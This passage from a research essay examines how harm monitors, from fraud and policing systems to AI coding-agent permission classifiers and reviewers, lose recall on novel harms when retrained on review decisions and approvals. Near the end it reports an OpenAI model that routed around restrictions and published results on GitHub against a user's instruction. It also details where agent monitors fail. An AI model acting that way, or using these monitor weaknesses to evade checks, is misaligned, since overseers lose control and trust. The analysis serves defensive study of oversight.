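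Stable and optimal models lie close together when the model has only a weak effect on the data and the loss is well behaved. Otherwise, finding the optimal model is hard. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces. To check whether it is optimal, the operator would also need to know what data every other model would produce.

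In the two-type model, zero recall for the novel scheme is a stable point, and retraining converges to it because $c\,h$ is below 1. The operator would see that the monitor no longer changes between rounds and might take this as success. The recorded loss wouldn't reveal the problem either, because if unflagged cases count as benign, the predictions of a monitor that flags nothing match its labels perfectly. In a related result, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however much they influence the events, but are often undesirable.

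### Patrols that follow recorded crime

In the two-type model, the monitor can flag more familiar cases without flagging fewer novel ones. Feedback does more damage when different kinds of case compete for the same reviewers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem for police who send patrols wherever earlier patrols recorded crime.

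In one model of policing, a single officer covers two districts, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Ideally, each district's share of the patrols would come to match its share of the crime.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so the records can't be used to tell that the districts are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second district's share of patrols approaches 100%, even though it has only 52% of the crime. Each visit that uncovers a crime makes another visit to that district more likely, so a small difference in crime rates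 leads to a growing difference in patrols.

Ensign and colleagues ran simulations using drug-crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. When patrols were split between the two districts with the most recorded crime, the top district should have received 56.7% of them. It ended up with all the patrols when the simulation counted only crimes that patrols found.

Residents' reports reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of patrols. Even this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, regardless of where the police go.

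Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by dropping some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the system ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. The remaining records are in proportion to the true crime rates, because the extra deletions cancel the effect of the extra visits. Zadrozny's weighting of reviewed cases has the same purpose. In 300 simulated years with the policing software PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs and didn't converge to the right share. With the correction, they stayed around that share but were still noisy.

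Like Zadrozny's weighting, the correction can't make up for cases that had no chance of review, such as payments below a fraud monitor's fixed cut-off. The method also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If reviewers recognise only half the cases of a new fraud scheme, dropping or reweighting records won't restore the other half.

### When a blocked case counts as fraud

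Fraud detection systems that block cases automatically can have the opposite problem, because nobody learns whether a blocked case was fraud. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, say that companies commonly reuse blocked cases, such as refused account applications, as confirmed fraud when they train the next model. An honest applicant who was refused is then labelled as a fraudster in the training data.

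Banks often choose a threshold that should block no more than 5% of genuine applicants. Suppose 10,000 genuine people apply each month and the first monitor blocks 500 of them. The bank records all 500 as fraudsters, so the next monitor learns to block similar people. The bank then sets the new threshold to also block 5% of the roughly 9,500 people it would still record as genuine, which adds 475. The true false-positive rate is now 9.75%, but the bank's records still show 5%. After two more rounds, the true rate would be about 18.5%.

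Pombal and colleagues simulated this loop with more than 500,000 real applications to a large retail bank, collected over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. They trained four models in sequence, moving forward a month each time, and labelled as fraud every application that an earlier model had flagged. The bank would have believed throughout that its false-positive rate was 5%. The true rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, when the rate for younger applicants was 15%.

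Discarding older training data seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and true rates, but it widened the difference between age groups. Separate thresholds for each group didn't solve the problem either, because the bank would have set them using the same wrong labels.

The monitor in this experiment could still learn from fraud it missed, because the researchers assumed that fraud on an opened account eventually comes to light. A system without such outside evidence could make both errors at once. If it counted every blocked case as harmful and every other case as benign, it would block more and more honest people who resembled known fraudsters and get no fraud labels for the novel fraud it let through.

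To simulate fraudsters adapting, the researchers also added two artificial features that helped identify fraud in one group of customers during training but became useless afterwards. They trained 50 models, and the ones that would have performed best without this change were no longer the best after it. The models had relied on the two features and failed to learn other useful patterns in the data. An operator who picks each new monitor by its results on past fraud could therefore pick one that performs worse than the alternatives when fraudsters adapt.

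### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Biased selection can harm people even before retraining adds to it. *Look and You Will Find It* (Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, 2023) cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2021 it emerged that the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration had unlawfully used applicants' citizenship in fraud investigations, and that its risk model included Dutch citizenship as a factor. Officials subjected people of other nationalities to excessive checks and wrongly accused many of them of fraud.

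If investigators mainly check one group, most of the fraud they find will be in that group, even if all groups commit fraud at the same rate. A model trained on those results may then direct investigators to the same group again. Weerts and colleagues don't show that the Dutch authorities retrained their model in this way, so the case is evidence of harm from biased selection, not of a retraining loop.

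Researchers studied the feedback loop in a simulation with artificial card payments. The true fraud rate was 10% for both men and women, but the first training set made fraud look more common in one group. The model received 3,340 new payments a day for 25 days. Each day, analysts labelled the payments with the highest scores, and the researchers retrained the model on all the labels collected so far.

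When analysts could check only 1% of payments, the inequality between the groups grew over time. When they could check 10%, the alerts were more varied and the model partly corrected its initial bias. These limits allowed about 33 and 334 checks a day, while about 334 fraudulent payments arrived daily. At the 1% limit, analysts could have used every check on fraud from one group and still left most of that group's fraud unchecked.

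Weerts and colleagues then reserved 10% to 50% of the checks for exploration. Small random samples made the alerts more balanced but didn't improve the error rates. Choosing the payments with the least certain predictions worked better, and more exploration gave better results. But this method would probably miss a new scheme if the model confidently classified the scheme's payments as safe.

The simulation favoured retraining by assuming that analysts never made mistakes and fraud never changed, although it also made retraining harder by assuming that no customer ever reported a fraud. The researchers call the results preliminary and leave repeated runs and tests on real data to future work.

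## What tuning on known cases does to recall for novel ones

The two-type model predicts that a monitor's overall recall can rise while its recall on a novel scheme falls. To check this on a working detector, a researcher needs harmful cases of a type that wasn't used to build it. Setting aside individual cases for testing, as machine-learning researchers usually do, isn't enough because a new case of a familiar scheme still resembles the old ones. In a held-out-type test, the researcher sets aside whole types of harm, tunes the monitor on the rest and then measures recall on both groups.

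### A simulated company under attack

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) ran this kind of test in a simulated company modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simulated company's 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 services generate about 415,000 log events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage. It also records which events belong to an attack, so recall can include attacks that no detector flagged, which is rarely possible with real logs.

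Sixteen of the 26 attack types existed when Canale fixed the detection rules, and the other ten came later. The tuning imitated what a security team does. During a 12-hour warm-up, the system recorded which detection rules fired on benign activity, and for which people and machines. It then added a suppression rule for each case to stop that detection rule from firing on the same person or machine again.

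Some of the detectors combine signals from several sources. Fusion adds up weak evidence about one person or machine and discounts rules that fire often. Graph fusion also passes some suspicion to linked people and machines, for example from a laptop to its owner. The complete pipeline adds a language model, Gemini 4, which may close some less risky alerts.

| Detector | Recall, 16 earlier types | Recall, 10 later types |
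|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 85% | 22% |
| Tuned fusion | 90% | 22% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 97% | 30% |
| Complete pipeline | 88% | 17% |

In separate runs, the complete pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types and 14 of 81 attacks of the later types. In three more simulated periods, generated after the design was final, its detection stage found 84% of attacks of the earlier types and 19% of the later ones.

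The language model did not affect the 88% and 17% recall figures. The detection stage missed the other 67 later attacks, so they never reached the language model. If a company retrained this pipeline on the verdicts of reviewers who made no mistakes, later types would make up 14 of the 127 confirmed attacks, or 11%, although they were 39% of all attacks.

The pipeline's overall recall was 61% because the simulator produced so many attacks of the later types. If those types made up only 5% of attacks, overall recall would be about 85% and would hide the problem, as in the earlier agent-platform example.

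### Tuning or difficulty

The drop from 85% to 22% doesn't prove that tuning caused the loss, since the later types may simply be harder to detect. The effect of tuning on new types is

$$r_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{new}} - r_{\text{untuned}}^{\text{new}},$$

where $r$ is recall. If untuned rules had found 85% of the later attacks, tuning would have cost 63 percentage points. If they had found 22%, it would have cost nothing. Canale's comparison of the two batches covers only tuned detectors, so it cannot tell these possibilities apart.

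The overall figures narrow the range. The rules found 69% of all attacks before the exceptions and 60% after. An exception can only remove alerts, so the original rules must have found at least 85% of the earlier attacks. The reported averages imply that those made up about 61% of the total. The original rules' recall on the later types was therefore at most

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.61 \times 0.85}{0.39} \approx 0.44.$$

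The exceptions may have halved recall on the later types, from 44% to 22%, or they may have done no harm there. Either way, most of the gap between the batches existed before the exceptions. For fusion, the exceptions barely changed overall recall (62% before and 63% after) and cut false alerts from 30 a day to 11. However, Canale created the exceptions only once per run, so the experiment doesn't test suppression drift.

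The rest of the gap could come from writing the rules with the earlier attacks in mind, which is also a form of tuning, or from differences between the batches. Eight of the sixteen earlier types, but none of the ten later ones, are attacks inside software containers, which a rule can often recognise from a single system call. Nearly every detector missed six of the later types, such as an account that appears in Zurich and then, 40 minutes later, in São Paulo. The main exception was a detector that looks for unusual sequences of events, but it raised about 14,000 false alerts a day.

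Three of the six involve moving unusually large amounts of data, for example by reading whole database tables. Even the sequence detector found few of these attacks. Canale then added baselines for how much data each user or service normally moves at each hour of the day. With these, graph fusion found 29 of 39 such attacks, up from none, without more false alerts. A version that ignored the hour missed 12 of the 14 attacks that copied data between sites, because nightly backups also copy a lot of data.

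So these attacks were detectable, but only after someone chose to measure the right thing. Canale could see the gap because the simulator listed the missed attacks, which reviewers working only from the pipeline's alerts would not have seen.

Training on familiar attacks doesn't always narrow what a detector can find. Canale also trained a model to combine the signals from the rules and the behaviour baselines. The model found 59% of attacks within a budget of ten false alerts a day, compared with 45% for fusion with hand-set weights. A version trained only on the first sixteen attack types also found 59%. The paper doesn't break this result down by batch, but the model apparently lost little from being trained without the later types.

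### A triage model that closes alerts

The same simulator provides a more direct test of training on labelled alerts. Canale fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to decide whether an alert should go to an analyst or be closed as benign. The training alerts included none from the ten later attack types. Only four of those types produced alerts at this stage, so the test set contains 83 alerts from those four, 170 from familiar types and 159 false alerts.

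| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Held-out attack alerts closed | False alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Two supervised passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

Before training, the model wrongly closed all 83 alerts for held-out attacks. Training on labels for familiar attacks made it much better at recognising the held-out ones, but after one pass through the labelled alerts it still wrongly closed them more than three times as often as familiar ones. A second pass helped further without changing how many false alerts the model closed. Recall improved on both familiar and held-out types, though a gap between them remained.

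The size of the gap depends largely on one attack type, the use of emergency access when there is no emergency. It accounts for 56 of the 83 held-out alerts and 25 of the 30 that the model wrongly closed after one pass. The model wrongly closed 5 of the other 27 alerts, or 19%, which is much closer to the 11% for familiar types.

A possible explanation is that the model learned to treat emergency access as a sign of a harmless alert, because the training data included engineers using it legitimately during outages but no examples of its abuse. Real review data could easily have the same problem, because a company is likely to have many labelled examples of the legitimate activity that a new attack imitates.

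Reinforcement learning made the model worse on both kinds of attack. In this method, the model gives several answers to each alert and learns to favour those that earn the highest reward. The main part of the reward gave 1 point for closing a false alert and 0 for sending it to review. For a real attack, the model lost 1 point for closing the alert and gained 0.5 for sending it to review. If the probability of an attack is $p$, closing the alert has the higher expected reward when

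$$1-2p > 0.5p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.4.$$

For comparison, the earlier example, in which a miss cost 40 times as much as a false alert, gave a cut-off of 2.4%. A model that followed this reward would close many alerts that a company with those costs would want someone to check.

Canale suggests this incentive caused the extra closures but couldn't confirm it. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5 lowered the held-out figure from 57% to 43% in one run and raised it from 68% to 70% in another. The training method partly cancels such changes. It compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards to a common spread, so when the only answers are "close" and "review", the size of the penalty has no effect. The model also learned nothing from most alerts, because all eight answers earned the same reward.

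In a version trained on all attack types, the same reinforcement step reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. That was a single run, but it suggests that the harm from reinforcement learning depends on the starting model and the reward. Using review decisions to set the reward would create a further problem, because if a reviewer had mistakenly dismissed a novel attack, the model would earn a point for closing similar alerts.

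The labels in these experiments came from the simulator, not from reviewers, and were always correct, so the results concern narrow training data rather than human error. Canale's paper is a single-author preprint that tests an architecture Canale designed. The simulated company had nearly perfect logs and far more attacks than a real one would, about 49 a day in the two-day runs. The detectors did much worse on real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Within a limit of 100 false alerts a day, they found the activity of a test attack team only once, through a single alert.

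### Retraining on malware

A separate experiment in the same paper shows the benefits of retraining. Canale trained a malware classifier on the first three months of BODMAS, a public dataset of Windows programs, and tested it on the next eleven. The monthly share of malware from families not in the training data grew from 1.3% to as much as 18%. The classifier caught 70–96% of the malware from these new families, depending on the month, and 97–99% of the malware from known families.

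Monthly retraining generally helped. In July 2020, the retrained classifier caught more malware than the original (99.5% compared with 96.2%) but also flagged more harmless files (0.19% compared with 0.06%). In February, the retrained classifier caught less malware (95.9% compared with 98.6%) but flagged fewer harmless files (0.03% compared with 0.62%).

Canale doesn't report the retrained classifier's recall on new families separately, but a minimum can be calculated from the July figures. Families missing from the first three months made up 18.1% of July's malware. Even if all the malware the retrained classifier missed came from these families, it caught about 97% of their files, compared with 94% for the original.

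Many of those families had probably appeared in the monthly updates by then. The improvement therefore shows how quickly a classifier can catch up once a new family has labels, but not how well it detects a family on first appearance. The test includes malware that the classifier failed to flag, because every file in the dataset has a label. A monitor retrained on review decisions would have no labels for the files it had passed as safe, so its improvement might be smaller.

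### A production system with expert feedback

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system at the online retailer JD.com that does learn from people's decisions. A language model investigates suspicious customers and transactions using a knowledge base of past cases, known warning signs and innocent explanations. Experts review its analyses. Their corrections can change the knowledge base immediately and also become training examples for periodic updates to the model.

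In one of the paper's examples, 20 restaurant deliveries were ordered from the same internet address. A general-purpose language model took this as proof of bots or coordinated fraud. The experts knew that people in an office or on a campus often share an internet address, so such a cluster can be harmless. Adding this explanation to the knowledge base should prevent many false accusations, but it could also lead the model to excuse fraudsters who work from such a place, unless it looks for other evidence.

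In tests on the live platform, experts accepted 82% of the system's analyses, and the number of investigations completed each day rose by 387%. Lu and colleagues also report a 90-day evaluation in which fraudsters changed their tactics and performance fell twice, but recovered both times as the system updated. The best acceptance rate increased by around 3.5%. This is evidence that expert feedback can help a production system keep up with changing fraud, at least among cases that already look suspicious.

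The acceptance rate covers only cases in the investigation queue, so it does not measure fraud that never raised suspicion. It could also rise if experts began to defer to the model's explanations. The recovery would be stronger evidence of better recall if the company had also checked a sample of customers nobody suspected.

### Labels from outside the alert queue

The security company CrowdStrike collected some labels that didn't depend on its existing alerts. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, studied attackers who misuse the company's security software, for example by logging in with a customer's stolen account and switching off detections. Known cases were rare, so the researchers mainly used a method that looks for unusual activity without needing labels. They combined its score with risk factors that investigators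 had ranked by hand.

They tested the system on known cases from four sources. Some were true positives from the existing detection rules, and others came from threat hunts, in which specialists search for intruders. Investigators had found a third group without any automated alert, and the company's own testers produced the last by staging attacks, as a red team might do to test an agent monitor. Using only confirmed alerts would have unfairly favored the old rules, which had caught all of those cases.

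Drew and colleagues report that the new system covered 35% more product abuse than the rules and raised 30% fewer alerts a month. This suggests that a detector built around unusual behaviour can find harm that hand-written rules miss without giving reviewers more work. However, the researchers work for CrowdStrike, and coverage includes only known incidents, so abuse that escaped the rules, the threat hunts and the manual investigations doesn't count as a miss.

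The system's recall also falls when it examines fewer events. All the known abuse in the researchers' data fell within the most unusual 20% of events, but the top 2.5% contained only about 40% of it. A new kind of abuse that looked fairly ordinary could fall below either cut-off. The comparison with the rules also doesn't show the effect of repeated retraining, because it compares two kinds of detector rather than one detector before and after an update.

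### What the studies leave untested

In a full test of the feedback loop, the monitor's alerts would have to determine which cases people label, and the monitor would have to be retrained on those labels over several rounds. The test would also have to measure recall on a new kind of harm, including cases the monitor didn't flag.

| Test | Do alerts decide what gets labelled? | Do people supply the labels? | Are there repeated updates? | Does it measure missed novel harm? |
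|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, attack detection | No | No | No | Yes |
| Canale, triage model | Yes, but the labels are always correct | No | No | Only among alerts |
| Canale, malware | No | Not tested | Yes, monthly | Only as part of overall recall |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, only suspicious cases | Yes | Yes | Not through the acceptance rate |
| Drew and colleagues | Only for some cases | Yes, for most cases | Not tested | Only for known incidents |

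None of these studies tests the whole loop. JD.com's system is closest to how a company would use such a loop, but its acceptance rate leaves out the missed cases that matter most for novel harm. The simulated attacks reveal those misses, but they don't involve reviewers or repeated retraining.

Researchers could run a fuller experiment in a simulator like Canale's by introducing a new attack type, having people review only the alerts, and retraining the monitor on the reviewers' verdicts for several rounds. They could retrain a second copy on the true labels for all events, including those that neither copy flagged. If only the first copy lost recall on the new attack, the cause would be the review process rather than the difficulty of the attack.

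## Review decisions as training data for monitors of AI agents

Coding agents generate many human decisions, since users approve or refuse an action at every permission prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have described using human decisions to test or configure their monitors. None of them describes retraining a monitor's weights on users' permission decisions, and no other AI laboratory appears to have reported doing so, though some may do it without saying so. The full loop that fraud departments run is therefore a projection for AI agents, although companies already use several parts of it.

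### Human decisions as a yardstick

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox in place of the user. In the paper's illustration of its use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within the sandbox. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which refuses 7.

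To test whether the reviewer would get in people's way, the researchers ran it on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and report that it approved 99.1% of them. This measure treats the user's approval as the right answer, so refusing a dangerous action that a careless user had approved would lower the reviewer's score. In a separate safety test on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far and 99.3% of those prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions. Testing on synthetic cases discourages developers from building a reviewer that simply copies users' habits, but only for the dangers those cases include.

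Cursor also tests its reviewer on human-made data. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak reduced about 12 hours of internal developer sessions to 6,122 labelled rows, partly by removing duplicates of common actions. They added synthetic cases because the worst actions seldom occur in normal work. When they changed the categories that the reviewer had to recognise, they relabelled or rebuilt the test set because the old labels reflected an outdated policy. Relabelling or rebuilding is the remedy for label drift, and it is practical for a few thousand rows. A company that trained on every user's approvals would have far more data to relabel, and often no record of why the user had approved an action.

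### The test set behind auto mode

Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions shows in more detail how human decisions can shape an agent monitor. Anthropic measured the two stages of its auto mode classifier on these actions, on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
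|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. It reduces needless blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 ordinary actions. A miss rate of 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

Even this interval is valid only if the 52 actions are a fair sample of dangerous ones, and the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. If everybody had overlooked another 100 dangerous actions, and the classifier would have caught half of them, its true miss rate would be 39%. These figures are invented, and the overlooked actions could also be easier for a classifier to catch than for a person, but the test set cannot show whether they are.

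The 52 actions also influenced the classifier's design. Besides tuning the first stage against them, Anthropic used them to compare versions of the classifier that received different information. Adding the agent's own prose and the output of its tools worsened results on this test set. A version that received only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because Anthropic used the same actions to design the classifier and to calculate its final score, the score probably overstates the classifier's performance somewhat.

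### What approvals would teach a monitor

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives an idea of what would happen if a company did train on permission decisions. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
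| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. If the testers' decisions had been used as labels, 910 dangerous commands would have entered the training data as benign. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier correctly blocked, so 85% of these correct blocks would have counted as false alarms. A team that trusted the labels would have loosened the classifier as a result.

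Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with alert fatigue. Long sessions also produce the most decisions. A user who answers 200 prompts gives three quarters of those answers after the fiftieth, so the least careful decisions could make up most of the training data.

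Refusals would also be poor labels. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts, presumably mostly for reasons other than danger. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are dangerous, as in the earlier agent-platform example. If users refuse dangerous commands as often as the testers did, they refuse about 14 of them, along with some 30,000 harmless ones. A refused command is then about five times as likely to be dangerous as an approved one, but fewer than one refusal in 2,000 is of a dangerous command. Late in a session, the refusal rate for dangerous commands would be 5%, close to the 3% for all prompts, so even this weak signal would almost vanish.

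The study has several limits. Anthropic published it when it made auto mode the default in its own product. The testers had none of their own code at risk and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have helped the classifier. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real actions. Anthropic concedes in its March post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

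People also do better in some settings than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The participants saw plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands and answered only 18 prompts, either of which may have helped. Many of the seven actions were also mild, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

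Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users manually approved actions with sessions that ran in auto mode. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and its safety pipeline had already flagged them for review. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

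Selective labels make this comparison hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

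### Allow-rules as suppression rules

Claude Code's permission rules, or allow-rules, work as suppression rules because they let matching commands run without review. Anthropic reports that the share of active command-line users with at least one such rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

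Some tools now write these rules from the user's history. According to Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, Claude Code has a built-in command that does the following:

1. It reads the transcripts of up to 50 recent sessions and counts the agent's shell commands and calls to outside tools.
2. It keeps only those that read data without changing anything, and drops any that could run arbitrary code.
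3. It suggests up to 20 that appeared at least three times, starting with the most frequent, and adds them to the list of permitted commands.

The restriction to read-only commands limits the damage from a bad rule, though a read-only command can still display a password. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. *Hedwig and the Case for Dynamic Autonomy* (2026), an article on an independent blog, describes how Codex proposes rules based on the user's pattern of approvals. It points out that a rule that matches the start of a command treats adding a test file the same as adding a production configuration file. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* describes a paused plan to save approvals that currently expire at the end of a session. Under that plan, an approval given in a throwaway project could still apply when the same user worked on something important.

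These designs use a count of past behaviour or approvals to determine which actions no longer go to a person for review. Neither count records whether the action did harm. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules, but 15 actions that exceeded the user's request ran under those rules without a prompt.

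OpenAI tries to keep exceptions narrow. According to its *Auto-review* guide, a user who disagrees with the reviewer can approve one retry of the exact action it refused. The reviewer sees this approval but may refuse again, and the approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The guide advises teams with too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox or add precise rules before making the reviewer more lenient. But Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

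Users are also making fewer permission decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards, unless a setting changes this. Users in auto mode mostly react to blocks, whereas in manual mode they also decide on commands that a monitor would not flag. The remaining decisions therefore cover little beyond what the monitor has flagged, which makes them even more like a fraud investigator's.

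### Prototypes that learn from approvals

University researchers have built a system that does update its weights on permission decisions. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent with a separate logistic regression model that decides when to check in with the developer. The model uses 13 features of each proposed action, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. It updates after every decision. In the textbook form of such an update, with features $x$, weights $w$, learning rate $\eta$, and $d=1$ for an approval or 0 for a refusal,

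$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(d-\hat p)\,x,$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of approval. Each approval therefore raises $\hat p$ for similar actions. In the researchers' demonstration, the agent asks first only when an action scores below 0.20. It carries out actions between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them for inspection afterwards, and above 0.90 it proceeds silently. Five approvals on a utility file are enough to lower the bar for that file in later sessions.

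Hedwig also treats approval of at least 90% of actions as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so the average user would qualify, whether they approve out of well-founded trust or habit. Hedwig provides some protection against this by letting developers set hard limits that learning cannot override and withdraw trust from one type of change without resetting everything else.

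Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They trained it on 20 synthetic decisions, repeated three times, from either a cautious or a permissive imaginary developer. With the cautious history, it checked in six times and covered all four operations that a language-model judge rated necessary. With the permissive history, it checked in four times, though the judge rated none necessary. The test shows that approvals change the system's behaviour, but no real developers took part. The judge also assessed only whether a check-in suited the developer's stated preferences, not whether an action was harmful.

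The same distinction matters for the model of data-sharing choices in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues. They asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should be able to share in various situations, and trained a model to predict the answers. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% when the model had none of the person's earlier choices, and a history of one to four requests raised it by 10.8%.

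"Right" here means that the model predicted what the person chose. Wu and colleagues found that people often shared more than was appropriate. If somebody gives a booking tool their passport number for a domestic flight, the model is marked right for predicting that. Fewer participants granted automatic permission when the assistant had made mistakes, so a permission also reflects how much the user trusts the agent at that moment. This is another source of label drift, because the same request may get a different answer after the agent improves.

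### Attacks with known answers

Developers can avoid depending on users' verdicts by making their own harmful cases. In a pilot campaign described in its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. Apollo knew which actions were harmful because it had created the failures, so the labels didn't depend on whether the monitor had flagged an action or a user had been paying attention.

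Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public and what uncommitted work it contained. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

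This is the best public evidence that an agent monitor can learn from independently made examples of harm and improve on cases outside the set used to fix it. It is weaker evidence about novel behaviour, because the same company produced both sets of attacks, so the unseen ones may have resembled the others, and the posts don't report a separate test on held-out attack types. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were or whether the changes caused more false alarms. It also warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in normal use.

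### Failures that evaluations missed

When OpenAI began using a new model internally, it found failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way to continue. In one case, a user had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it also published them on GitHub.

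The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the trajectory, the whole sequence of actions, instead of judging each action separately. When the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the model continue if the alarm is false.

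OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity, but it gives no counts. The model didn't always repeat its original behaviour, because of randomness and because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly.

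OpenAI then restored limited access. It says the first safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned them to interrupt users less, without weakening them. It doesn't say what data it used for the tuning. If it used the cases in which users chose to continue, the tuning would create the same feedback loop that fraud departments have, including the uncertainty about whether "continue" meant "harmless". OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This is encouraging, but it covers only what OpenAI has noticed, and rerunning old incidents can't show how well the tuned monitor would detect something new.

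### Where agents differ from card fraud

A user who approves an agent's action only gives consent, whereas a cardholder who says "I didn't buy that" gives an investigator a fact about the payment. In one example from *Shall We Approve?*, the same command for clearing out old build files deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does. A user who saw only the command could approve it in both. Apollo lists the meaning of user authorisation among the open problems for people who build monitors.

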